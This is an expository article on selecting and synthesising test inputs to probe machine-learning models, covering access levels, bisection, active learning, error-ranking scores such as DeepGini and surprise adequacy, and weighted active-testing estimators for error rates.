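# Choosing and generating test samples that reveal how a model behaves and what queries can extract from it

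## What test samples can reveal about a model

A probing sample is an input chosen or constructed because a machine-learning model's answer to it will be informative. Auditors use probing samples to find a model's errors, work out which features drive its decisions, check that a company still runs the model it claims to run, and judge whether private records went into the training data. Attackers use the same kinds of sample to fool a model, copy it or learn about the people in its training data. The methods come from several fields with separate vocabularies, including software testing, computer security and active learning, in which a program selects examples for people to label.

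Treating a model as a function makes it easiest to see what these uses share. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes most models as a function $h_\theta(x)$. The input $x$ is usually a list of numbers called features, and $\theta$ is the parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. One of the survey's running examples is a classifier that takes a software file and returns "malicious" or "benign". Someone who has never seen $\theta$ can still send in files and note the answers. A query is one input together with the answer it returns, and the query budget is the number of queries a tester can make.

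The usual way to test a model is to hold back a random part of the data and count how often the model's answers match the known labels. The resulting accuracy estimates an average over the distribution the data came from. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can therefore score very well and still be wrong on most inputs in regions where that distribution has little data. If a failure occurs on one input in 100,000, about 90% of random test sets of 10,000 inputs will not include it.

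A tester learns little from most answers in a random test set, because she could have predicted them. If she gives "yes" a probability $p$ beforehand, a yes-or-no answer provides $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits of information on average, which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $p=0.99$. Choosing samples well therefore mostly means looking for inputs whose answers she can't yet predict confidently.

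### What comes back from a query

A model returns at least a label. From labels alone, a tester learns which side of a decision an input falls on, but not how narrowly. A score, typically a probability for each class, also shows the margin. If a model refuses two loan applications with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, both get the same label, but the scores show that the first was a near miss. A tester with access to scores can also change a feature slightly and see whether the score moves towards the other answer or away from it.

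A language model picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and some services report the logarithms of those probabilities. A tester who sees only text would need to repeat a prompt about 10,000 times, on average, to see a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With log-probabilities, the tester can get that probability from one query, provided the service reports it for that token. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), log-probabilities allow more accurate estimates of what a model can do, but they may also let outsiders work out details of its architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a fraction of public services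 offer them.

The deepest access covers activations, the numbers that the internal layers compute on the way to an output, and gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each input feature or weight changes. One gradient computation gives this rate for every pixel value in an image. A tester who sees only the model's scores would have to estimate it by changing the values one at a time, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list gradient-based attacks, attacks on activations and the study of internal mechanisms among the techniques that testers can't use with queries alone.

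Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, but not weights or activations, while white-box access lets them inspect weights, activations and gradients. The term for access in between, "grey-box", is used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both apply it to token probabilities, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to deployment logs and system prompts. Two audits "with grey-box access" may have had almost no access in common, so a test report should list what the tester received.

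*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because queries give concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, but they argue that the space of inputs is far too large to cover, so testers choose inputs by rules of thumb, which biases the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors often get no more than black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only one week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. With so little access and time, what evaluators can learn depends heavily on which samples they send.

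### Finding a boundary in ten queries

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. With one input feature it can be a single point, with two it is a line or a curve, and with the thousands of pixels in an image it is a surface in too many dimensions to draw. Anyone who knows the boundary and which answer lies on each side can predict every label the classifier assigns.

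Suppose a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs yes above a threshold $t$ that the tester does not know. If $t$ is 0.3, she sends 1/2 and gets yes, so $t$ is below 1/2. She then sends 1/4 and gets no, and 3/8 and gets yes, so $t$ is between 1/4 and 3/8. Each further query halves this interval, so ten queries in total locate $t$ to within $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024.

Random queries narrow the range much more slowly. After $n$ of them, $t$ lies between the highest number that returned no and the lowest that returned yes. Each of these two numbers is on average about $1/(n+1)$ away from $t$, so the gap between them averages about $2/(n+1)$. Reaching an average gap of 1/1024 therefore takes about 2,047 random queries. Ten more bisecting queries would narrow the gap to about one part in a million, which would take about two million random queries.

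The same ten queries reveal the threshold to anyone who sends them. If the threshold is a lender's cut-off, an auditor can compare it with the lender's published policy, and a dishonest applicant can learn how far to inflate her income. A competitor can copy it, which is the simplest case of model extraction (building a copy of a model from its answers).

Bisection breaks down if answers are unreliable, because one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. *Human Active Learning*, by Castro, Kalish and colleagues, describes a procedure that tolerates wrong answers. The tester keeps a probability distribution over possible thresholds, queries its median and updates the distribution after each answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, a yes at 1/2 makes the lower half nine times as likely as the upper half without ruling the upper half out, and the next query goes to about 0.28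 instead of 1/4. For a slightly modified version of this procedure, the paper's bound on the expected error falls below 1/1024 after 69 queries. Bisection with reliable answers needs only ten, but the error still shrinks exponentially, whereas with random samples it can shrink no faster than $1/n$. People get only part of this advantage. In an experiment with 33 students, those who chose their own samples located a boundary better than those who watched random ones when the answers were reliable, but apparently no better when 40% of the answers were wrong.

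The limit is more serious when the inputs don't lie along a line. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* places $m$ points on a circle and supposes that a straight line separates the yes points from the no points. The line might cut off a single yes point, or none. A tester who has heard only no cannot rule out the last untested point, so she may need all $m$ queries, as many as if she had not chosen which points to test. (If every possible way of dividing the points is equally likely, the expected number drops back to the order of $\log m$.) Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) gives a more extreme case. To find one hidden string of $n$ binary digits among all $2^n$, a learner that tests candidate strings may need $2^n-1$ queries, which is more than a million for 20 digits. Finding a backdoor, a rare trigger planted to change a model's behavior, can pose the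 same problem, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors.

### What makes a sample informative

On the line, the midpoint was the best next query under more than one description. On harder problems the descriptions come apart.

One useful property of a test sample is closeness to the model's decision boundary. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) describes uncertainty sampling, which picks the input whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5 or, with many classes, the one whose predicted distribution has the highest entropy. His toy demonstration has 400 points in two overlapping clouds. A linear classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty reached 0.9. In that setting a person supplies the labels, but a black-box tester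 can get them from the model under test and use them to train a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the first. The tester can then use the surrogate's boundary to choose where to query next.

Testers can also choose inputs by disagreement between models, which requires no scores. Several models may fit every answer collected so far and still differ elsewhere, so the tester queries an input on which they disagree. The set of all models that fit the answers is called the version space. In the threshold example, it is the remaining interval, which a query at the midpoint cuts in half. According to Settles, committees of two or three models work well in practice. Dasgupta proved a bound for the greedy version of the rule, which always queries the input that divides the remaining candidate models most evenly. With $N$ equally likely candidates, it needs on average at most $4\ln N$ times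 as many queries as the best possible strategy.

A sample can also be informative because its output changes when the model's weights change slightly. Consider a language model choosing between two tokens whose raw scores differ by $\Delta$. At temperature $T$, which controls how random the choice is, the leading token appears with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$. If $T$ is 0.001 and the tokens tie exactly, each appears half the time. If a small change to the weights then raises $\Delta$ to 0.01, the leading token appears 99.995% of the time. If the change had instead raised $\Delta$ from 1 to 1.01, a tester would have seen no difference. Inputs with such ties lie on the boundary between two outputs, and Chauvin and colleagues call them border inputs. They prove that, as the temperature falls to zero, the detectability of almost any small weight change grows without limit on these inputs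 and vanishes on all others.

Neither is closely related to how often an input appears in real use. Settles warns that uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers, points that lie on the boundary but resemble nothing else in the data. Such a point is nearly useless to a tester who wants to improve accuracy across ordinary inputs, but its oddness does not matter to one who is checking whether the weights have changed since last week.

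### Selecting samples and making them

The bisecting tester created each input as she needed it, which is synthesis. She could instead have used test selection, the usual name for choosing which existing inputs to label or run first. On the line, the two methods need nearly the same number of queries. With a pool of 2,047 random numbers sorted by size, eleven bisecting queries find the two neighbours between which the answer switches. Further queries from the pool cannot locate the switch more precisely than the gap between those neighbours.

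A pool shows where real inputs lie, which made-up inputs do not. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for "probably approximately correct" learning. That standard asks for a rule which, with high probability, errs on only a small share of the inputs drawn from an unknown distribution. The bisection example instead measures how precisely queries locate the threshold. Ten queries pin it to an interval of width 1/1024, but if half of all real applicants fall inside that interval, the tester may still mispredict many of them. A pool of real applications would have shown her this cluster before she made any queries.

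Synthesised queries also cause problems when people supply the labels. In Angluin's framework the learner may ask about any element of the input space, but she had already noted that a program asking about certain features of a tumour may struggle to produce a complete simulated X-ray that shows them. Baum and Lang had reported good empirical results in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* for a method that trains neural networks on synthesised queries, but in 1992 they described a failed attempt to apply it to handwritten digits, with people giving the answers. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the program typically asked about a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's responses were very inconsistent.

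The blurred image was close to the boundary, where bisection would have put it, but the human annotators had difficulty labelling it. Settles contrasts this with a laboratory robot that designed its own yeast experiments, using whether the yeast grew as the label. Its chosen experiments cost a hundredth as much as randomly generated ones. Like the yeast, a model under test gives a result for any input, even a blurred image, so synthesis suits a tester who wants to find where the model switches from one answer to another. To call an answer wrong, however, the tester needs someone to supply the right one, and an image between a 5 and a 7 may not have one. Synthesised tests for errors therefore need valid inputs, meaning inputs that people would recognise and label as belonging to the task.

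The kind of sample to send, and the access it takes, vary with the goal of the test:

| Testing goal | Access needed | Kind of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often a model errs in normal use | Labels | Random inputs from real use, with correct answers from people |
| Find errors with little labelling | Labels; scores help to rank the inputs | Existing inputs near the boundary, or on which similar models disagree |
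| Make a classifier fail | Labels; gradients make the search far cheaper | Synthesised inputs that cross the boundary and that people still recognise |
| Learn which features drive a decision | Labels or scores; activations for the internal mechanism | Pairs of inputs that differ in one feature |
| Draw out rare behaviour in a language model | Text output | Test conversations built around the behaviour in question |
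| Measure how much of a model queries can copy | Labels; scores and log-probabilities yield more per query | Inputs on which the candidate copies disagree |
| Judge whether a record was in the training data | Labels at least; scores or log-probabilities give finer evidence | The record itself, alongside similar records from outside the training data |
| Identify a model or detect a change in it | Output from repeated queries, or log-probabilities | Inputs at which the top two answers nearly tie |

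## Choosing existing data to find errors or to measure them

A tester who has thousands of unlabelled inputs and can pay for a few hundred labels may want to find as many of the model's mistakes as possible, so that its developers can fix them, or to estimate how often the model is wrong. A sample chosen for one of these purposes is usually poorly suited to the other.

Suppose a pool holds 9,000 easy inputs, on which the model errs 1% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, on which it errs 41% of the time. That makes 90 errors plus 410, or 5% of the pool. The tester can tell the two groups apart, perhaps by the model's confidence, but she doesn't know either error rate, and she can label only 500 inputs. If she picks them at random, she will find about 25 errors, and her estimate of the model's error rate will be roughly right. If she picks only hard inputs, she will find about 205 errors, but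 the 41% error rate in her sample will overstate the rate for the whole pool by 36 points.

### Ranking inputs by the model's uncertainty

Software testers use the term test prioritisation for ordering a pool so that the likeliest failures come first. For a classifier, the cheapest methods need only the probabilities that it returns. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared several such scores. Write $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest probabilities. Four of the scores, each arranged so that a higher value means more uncertainty, are:

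- maximum probability: $1-p_{(1)}$
- margin: $1-(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})$
- entropy: $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$
- DeepGini: $1-\sum_c p_c^2$

DeepGini has a simple reading. If someone drew two class labels independently from the model's probabilities, it is the chance that the two labels would differ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every class has the same share. Here is how the four scores treat four inputs to a classifier with three classes:

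| Class probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The scores rank only the top two rows differently. Margin ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) first because that input lies exactly on the boundary between two classes, while the other scores rank (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) first because all three classes remain plausible. With only two classes, all four scores produce the same ranking because each falls steadily as the higher probability rises from 0.5 to 1.

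All of these rankings also put the model's most confident errors at the bottom. Suppose the model is wrong about the last input, where it gave its answer a probability of 0.98. A tester who works down any of the rankings will label that input last, or never get to it. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, 10,000 inputs like this one will contain about 200 errors, all at the bottom of the list. A different formula for the same three probabilities can't help, because a correct answer and a wrong one with identical probabilities will always get identical scores.

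### Comparing inputs with the training data

To catch a confident error, the tester needs a sign other than low confidence that the input is unusual. Surprise adequacy provides one by comparing the network's activations for a test input with its activations for the training data. The likelihood-based version estimates the density of training activations around the test input's activations and takes the negative logarithm, so inputs in sparse regions score high.

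The distance-based version is a ratio. Let $a(x)$ be the activations for input $x$. The tester finds $x_1$, the training example closest to $x$ among those of the class the model predicted, and then $x_2$, the training example closest to $x_1$ among those of any other class. The score is

$$\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_1)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_1)-a(x_2)\rVert}.$$

If the model classifies a photograph as a cat, and its activations lie 2 units from the nearest training cat, which lies 4 units from the nearest dog, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. A photograph 6 units from the same cat scores 6/4 = 1.5, even if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 for both photographs. An input that DeepGini ranks last can therefore come near the top of this ranking.

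Surprise adequacy requires more access than DeepGini does. The tester must have the activations and all or much of the training data, which an outside auditor rarely gets. Surprise adequacy also takes longer to compute. In Weiss and Tonella's timing test, DeepGini ranked a set of handwritten digits in one or two seconds, while distance-based surprise took more than 17 minutes.

All these scores rate each input separately, so the top of a ranking can fill up with near-copies of one difficult case. Diversity-based selection scores the chosen set as a whole. One version, geometric diversity, uses a separate pre-trained network to extract a feature vector from each input. The vectors for the chosen inputs form the rows of a matrix $V$, and the method looks for the set with the largest $\det(VV^\top)$. This determinant is the squared volume that the feature vectors span. For two vectors of length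 1 at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for vectors at right angles. The method uses no information from the model under test, not even its answers, so it does not specifically favour inputs that the model gets wrong.

### How well the rankings find errors

To compare rankings, researchers usually report the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If a pool of $N$ inputs contains $M$ errors, and the $i$-th error comes at position $t_i$ in the ranking, then

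$$\mathrm{APFD}=1-\frac{t_1+t_2+\dots+t_M}{NM}+\frac{1}{2N}.$$

A random order scores 50% on average. DeepGini's ranking scores 12.5% if the last of the four inputs above is the only error, and 87.5% if the first is the only error.

Feng and colleagues introduced DeepGini in a 2020 paper and reported that it beat more elaborate methods. To check this, Weiss and Tonella wrote their own code without looking at the original and tested 39 methods on four tasks: classifying handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs and film reviews. They trained 100 models from scratch for each task because randomness in training can change which method performs best. They ranked both the ordinary test set and a harder one with added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

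| Test set | Maximum probability | DeepGini | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Digits, with corrupted inputs | 88.1% | 87.8% | 69.7% |
| Clothing, ordinary | 86.4% | 86.4% | 76.7% |
| Clothing, with corrupted inputs | 72.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 70.8% | 70.9% | 61.2% |
| Photographs, with corrupted inputs | 68.8% | 68.9% | 57.9% |
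| Film reviews, ordinary | 73.5% | 73.5% | 66.2% |
| Film reviews, with corrupted inputs | 68.9% | 68.9% | 65.2% |

DeepGini beat surprise adequacy, as Feng and colleagues had reported. It also beat methods based on neuron coverage (how much of a network's internal range a test exercises), most of which did little better than a random order. But it had no measurable advantage over a simpler score, one minus the highest probability. Margin and entropy also performed about as well as DeepGini. The tie was inevitable on film reviews because there are only two classes.

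The APFD figures are easy to misread across rows because the maximum score depends on the error rate. Even a perfect ranking scores only $1-M/(2N)$, since the errors can't all be in first place. Relative to that maximum, the scores worked best on models that rarely erred. The digit classifiers erred on less than 1% of the ordinary test set, so the maximum was about 99.6%, and DeepGini nearly reached it. The photograph classifiers erred on about 31%, so the maximum was near 85%, and DeepGini's 70.9% was only about 60% of the way from a random order to a perfect one.

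Confidence tends to be less reliable on inputs that don't resemble the training data, so a tester needs to know how well the rankings hold up under such a shift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, tested 15 selection methods on digits, film reviews, Android apps to be classified as malware or harmless, and a steering task for self-driving cars. Some pools contained only ordinary inputs. In others, half of the inputs were corrupted, came from a later year or a different collection, had a different mix of classes, or were adversarial (deliberately altered to make the model fail). Each method selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs.

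In the 22 classification settings, the 125 inputs with the highest distance-based surprise contained 105 errors on average. DeepGini found 59, and random selection and geometric diversity each found about 16. This is expected for geometric diversity, which ignores the model. The ranking of the methods changed little with the kind of shift.

Surprise adequacy lost to DeepGini in every row of Weiss and Tonella's table, but it won when Zhang and colleagues tested a transformer model (the type of network behind today's language models) on ordinary film reviews. There, 119 of its 125 picks were errors, against 63 for DeepGini. Weiss and Tonella also used a transformer on film reviews, and DeepGini led by seven points. They scored the ranking of the whole test set, however, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 200 of 25,000 reviews. The results could both be right if the few most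 surprising reviews are nearly all errors and the rest of the ranking is poor. The models and the code also differed, and neither study isolates the cause. A tester who has the activations can find out which ranking works for her own model by labelling the top 50 inputs from each.

Many of the errors a method finds can also come from the same fault. Zhang and colleagues grouped misclassified inputs into clusters with similar features and treated each cluster as one fault. To test this, they retrained models on 85% of the errors in one cluster. For digits, accuracy rose by 67 points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on the other clusters, which suggests that the clusters reflect partly separate faults. In the film reviews, selecting by surprise found 119 errors, which belonged to 2.5 clusters on average. Random selection found only 18 errors, but they came from 3.75 clusters. A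 method that combines uncertain ordinary inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found 31 errors in 7.5 clusters, which may be more useful than the 119 to developers who want to find different faults to fix.

Repetition may also matter when developers retrain a model on the inputs they labelled. In the classification settings, retraining on inputs chosen by distance-based surprise lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while retraining on those chosen by the best method raised it by 4.37 points. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, retraining on inputs chosen by DeepGini never beat retraining on randomly chosen inputs by more than 1.3 points.

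### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

DeepGini measures ambiguity, the degree to which two or more classes compete for the same input. Surprise adequacy mainly measures atypicality, or how much the input differs from the training data. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that each misses errors the other would catch, and they combine the two in a method called DuFP.

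DuFP measures distances between inputs using features from the network's second-to-last layer. For each class, it finds $r_c$, the distance from the test input to its $k$-th nearest training example of that class, and uses $r_c$ to estimate the density of the class around the test input. With $d$ features, the density is proportional to $1/r_c^{\,d}$. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. If the two classes have equally many training examples, this ratio is $(r_{\text{predicted}}/r_{\text{rival}})^d$. The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class, so it grows with $r_{\text{predicted}}$ and doesn't depend on $r_{\text{rival}}$.

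An input at distance 1 from its predicted class and 2 from the rival class is as ambiguous as one at distances 5 and 10, because the ratio is one half for both. But the second input is much further from the training data. DuFP takes the logarithms of the ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and adds them, usually with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 other rankings on six datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 settings and the second-highest in the other four. On ordinary and corrupted data, it beat DeepGini by only about half a point to five points. The four simple scores were again within about two points of one another in every setting, and several newer, slower methods did no better than these scores.

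DuFP's largest gains came on adversarial images, where DeepGini often did no better than shuffling the pool. DeepGini's APFD was 51.6% on clothing, 49.6% on photographs and 50.3% on house numbers, while DuFP's was 66.8%, 55.6% and 65.8%. DeepGini's poor results are surprising given earlier ones. Feng and colleagues had reported an APFD above 98% for it on adversarial digits, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 118 of its 125 picks from a pool with adversarial digits were errors. Weiss and Tonella considered such tests unfairly easy for DeepGini. They argued that an attack typically changes an image just enough to alter the label, so the original class remains a close runner-up, which is what DeepGini detects.

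The choice of attack probably affects the results a great deal. Li and colleagues mixed five methods, and some of them can keep altering an image after the predicted label has changed, until the model is confident in the wrong answer. An uncertainty ranking puts such errors at the bottom. A good result on one set of adversarial inputs is therefore weak evidence of how a score will do on another set, or on errors in ordinary use.

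Given these comparisons, a tester who has only the model's probabilities has good reason to start with the highest one and little reason to look for a cleverer formula. If she also has activations and training data, a combined score is worth trying, especially where she suspects confident errors. DuFP took about 13 seconds to rank the clothing images and 19 minutes to rank a set of 70,000 texts, which is little compared with the effort of labelling. However, the evidence for DuFP comes from its inventors, who tested surprise adequacy only in a form that Weiss and Tonella had found weaker than ranking by the raw surprise score. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether DuFP would beat the version that did well for Zhang and colleagues.

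### Why error-seeking samples give the wrong error rate

The better a ranking is at finding errors, the less its top inputs resemble the pool. Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing accuracy on each selected set with accuracy on the whole pool. The gap averaged about 2 points for random selection. It was 36 points for DeepGini and 73 for distance-based surprise, the best method at finding errors.

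More labels don't remove this bias. Even if the tester labeled all 1,000 of her hard inputs, she would still measure a raw error rate of 41% instead of 5%. The bias can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose models A and B both err on 5% of the pool, but on unrelated inputs. On the inputs that are hard for A, A errs 41% of the time and B about 5%, so B looks eight times as reliable. Testing on the inputs that are hard for B would reverse the result.

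Zhang and colleagues recommend diverse samples for estimating accuracy, and these came close, with average errors of about 2.2 points in the classification settings. Plain random selection did slightly better, at 1.97, and it also lets the tester calculate a standard error from the sample, which a set chosen for diversity does not. Four methods designed for estimating accuracy did worse than random selection, and one of them, DeepEST, was off by almost 23 points. DeepEST deliberately picks many likely errors, and the study used the plain accuracy on the selected inputs as its estimate. Such a sample can give a correct estimate only if the tester corrects for how the inputs were chosen.

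### Correcting the rate with weights

Active testing means choosing which inputs to label in order to estimate a model's performance with as few labels as possible. Like active learning, it labels the most informative inputs, but it uses the labels to evaluate a fixed model rather than to train one. The tester may favour hard inputs as long as she chooses at random, with a known, nonzero probability for every input.

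Suppose she draws $M$ inputs from a pool of $N$, and each draw picks input $i$ with probability $q_i$. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on that input, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{draws}}\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i}.$$

The factor $1/(Nq_i)$ is an importance weight, which makes an input count for less the more likely the tester was to pick it. If half of her draws go to the 1,000 hard inputs, each of those has $q_i=0.5/1{,}000$ and a weight of 0.2, and each easy input has a weight of 1.8. On average the estimate is $0.5\times0.41\times0.2+0.5\times0.01\times1.8=0.05$, which is the true rate.

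In practice nobody pays to label the same input twice, so the pool shrinks with each draw and the probabilities change. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator called LURE, which handles this by giving the $m$-th draw the weight

$$v_m=1+c_m\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right).$$

Here $q_m$ is the probability with which the tester picked that input from the ones still left, and $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is what that probability would be under uniform sampling. The factor $c_m=(N-M)/(N-m)$ adjusts for the shrinking pool. If she picks uniformly, $q_m=u_m$ and every weight is 1. If she labels the whole pool, $M=N$, so $c_m$ is 0 and every weight is again 1.

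The weights make the estimate right on average whatever the probabilities are, but bad probabilities make it very imprecise. If the tester draws an input that she was 100 times less likely to pick than under uniform sampling, and the model gets it wrong, that one error counts as roughly 100.

The best sampling probabilities depend on what she can predict. Berrada and colleagues describe probabilities proportional to the expected loss as ideal, and these would remove the sampling error altogether if she could foresee each loss exactly. In the example, she could at best know that easy inputs fail 1% of the time and hard ones 41%. Sampling in those proportions would give exactly the same standard error as random sampling, because she would draw so few easy inputs that every error among them would carry a large weight. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the error rate would give a standard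 error of about 0.65 points instead of 0.97.

### Dividing the labels between groups

The tester can avoid weights on individual draws by dividing the pool into groups, or strata, and sampling at random within each one. She multiplies the error rate she finds in each group by that group's share of the pool and adds up the results:

$$\hat R=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h .$$

$N_h$ is the number of inputs in group $h$, and $\hat p_h$ is the error rate in the sample from that group. The estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor, as long as every group gets at least one label.

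Neyman allocation, the best way to divide the labels, gives each group a number proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, its size times the standard deviation of the loss inside it. For errors scored 0 or 1, $\sigma_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. A group in which the model is always right, or always wrong, needs hardly any labels, because the loss is the same for every example in it.

In the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.0995 for the easy inputs and 0.492 for the hard ones. Multiplying by the group sizes gives about 896 and 492, so 323 of the 500 labels go to easy inputs and 177 to hard ones. Easy inputs still get most of the labels, because there are nine times as many of them. The standard error is

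$$\sqrt{0.9^2\times\frac{0.01\times0.99}{323}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.41\times0.59}{177}}\approx 0.0062,$$

or 0.62 percentage points. Random sampling has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/500}$, about 0.97 points, and would need about 1,230 labels to match it. (All these figures leave out a small correction for drawing without replacement.)

Other divisions of the same 500 labels show how far a tester can lean towards the hard inputs:

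| Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error of the weighted rate | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 450 | Random, about 50 | 0.97 points | 25 |
| 450 | 50 | 0.81 points | 25 |
| 323 | 177 | 0.62 points | 76 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.65 points | 105 |
| 50 | 450 | 1.29 points | 185 |
| 0 | 500 | No estimate possible | 205 |

Fixing the split at 450 easy and 50 hard inputs, instead of leaving it to chance, lowers the standard error to 0.81 points. An equal split is almost as precise as the optimum and finds 29 more errors, so a tester who wants both an error rate and a list of mistakes might well prefer it. Labelling 450 hard inputs makes the estimate worse than random sampling, because the other 50 labels have to represent 90% of the pool. If no easy inputs are labelled, there is no error rate for them to include in the weighted estimate. Weighting matters even at the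 optimum, where about 15% of the labelled inputs are errors, because reporting that raw figure would overstate the pool's error rate threefold.

Neyman allocation requires each group's standard deviation, which depends on the error rate the tester is trying to measure. She can first label a small random sample from each group to estimate the standard deviations roughly. The equal split shows that the estimates needn't be very accurate.

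### Active testing on language models

Another way to get rough estimates is to use a surrogate model. Berrada and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, and with Gemma 3, a small Google model. They tested text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about finance is positive or negative. They put a few labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt and had it predict the probability of each label for every input in the pool. They used these predictions to calculate the target model's expected loss on each input, which is highest where the surrogate and the target disagree, and sampled inputs in proportion to that loss.

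The squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling, averaged over tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. With random sampling, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so matching this reduction would take roughly 47% more labels. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for the 70-billion-parameter target, which limits the compute the method needs. The study estimated the models' average logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The saving may be different for a plain error rate.

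The method clearly failed in one case, when the larger Llama model served as both surrogate and target on a set of film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced this to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. The importance weights probably explain why those labels mattered so much. The tester rarely samples inputs on which both models are confident and correct, so any she does draw get a large weight. If the label on such an input is wrong, the loss is also large, and that single error shifts the estimate substantially.

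Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted LURE in two ways to tasks where models write out an answer instead of choosing a label. Neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. In their analysis, the surrogate and target are often confident about different questions. A question on which the surrogate is confident gets a low sampling probability, so if the target fails on it, the weight inflates that failure's effect on the estimate.

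Their alternative is to use the surrogate only for sorting questions into groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times. The tester puts answers with the same meaning together and calculates the entropy over these meanings, so that two phrasings of one answer don't count as uncertainty. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest go into four groups of equal size by entropy. Each group then gets labels in proportion to

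$$N_h\left(\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)}+0.75\right),$$

where $s_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. It takes the place of the unknown accuracy in Neyman's formula.

The constant 0.75 makes this a cautious version of Neyman allocation. The square root can never exceed 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain group. If the tester in the earlier example applied this rule with exact error rates, she would label about 430 easy inputs and 70 hard ones, and her standard error would be 0.73 points instead of 0.62. But she would lose less precision if the surrogate's estimates of which questions are hard were wrong.

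Liu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of exam-style questions and one set of questions about images, using Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series, always with a weaker model as the surrogate for a stronger one. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, equivalent to about 27 extra labels. On average, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 22.9% fewer labels. This saving is useful when each label takes an expert an hour, but the reduction in squared error is well short of the 60% that Neyman allocation achieves in the worked example, because a surrogate can't separate easy from hard questions as cleanly as the example does. All four benchmarks had answers that a program could check, so the results don't cover essays or advice, where graders disagree.

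A tester who reports a rate should also report its uncertainty, which is harder to estimate with importance weights than with random sampling. Berrada and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted losses and measures how much the estimate varies. They note that the bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here, because each draw depends on the earlier ones. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. With strata, the tester can use the ordinary formula for the standard error if each stratum has at least two labels.

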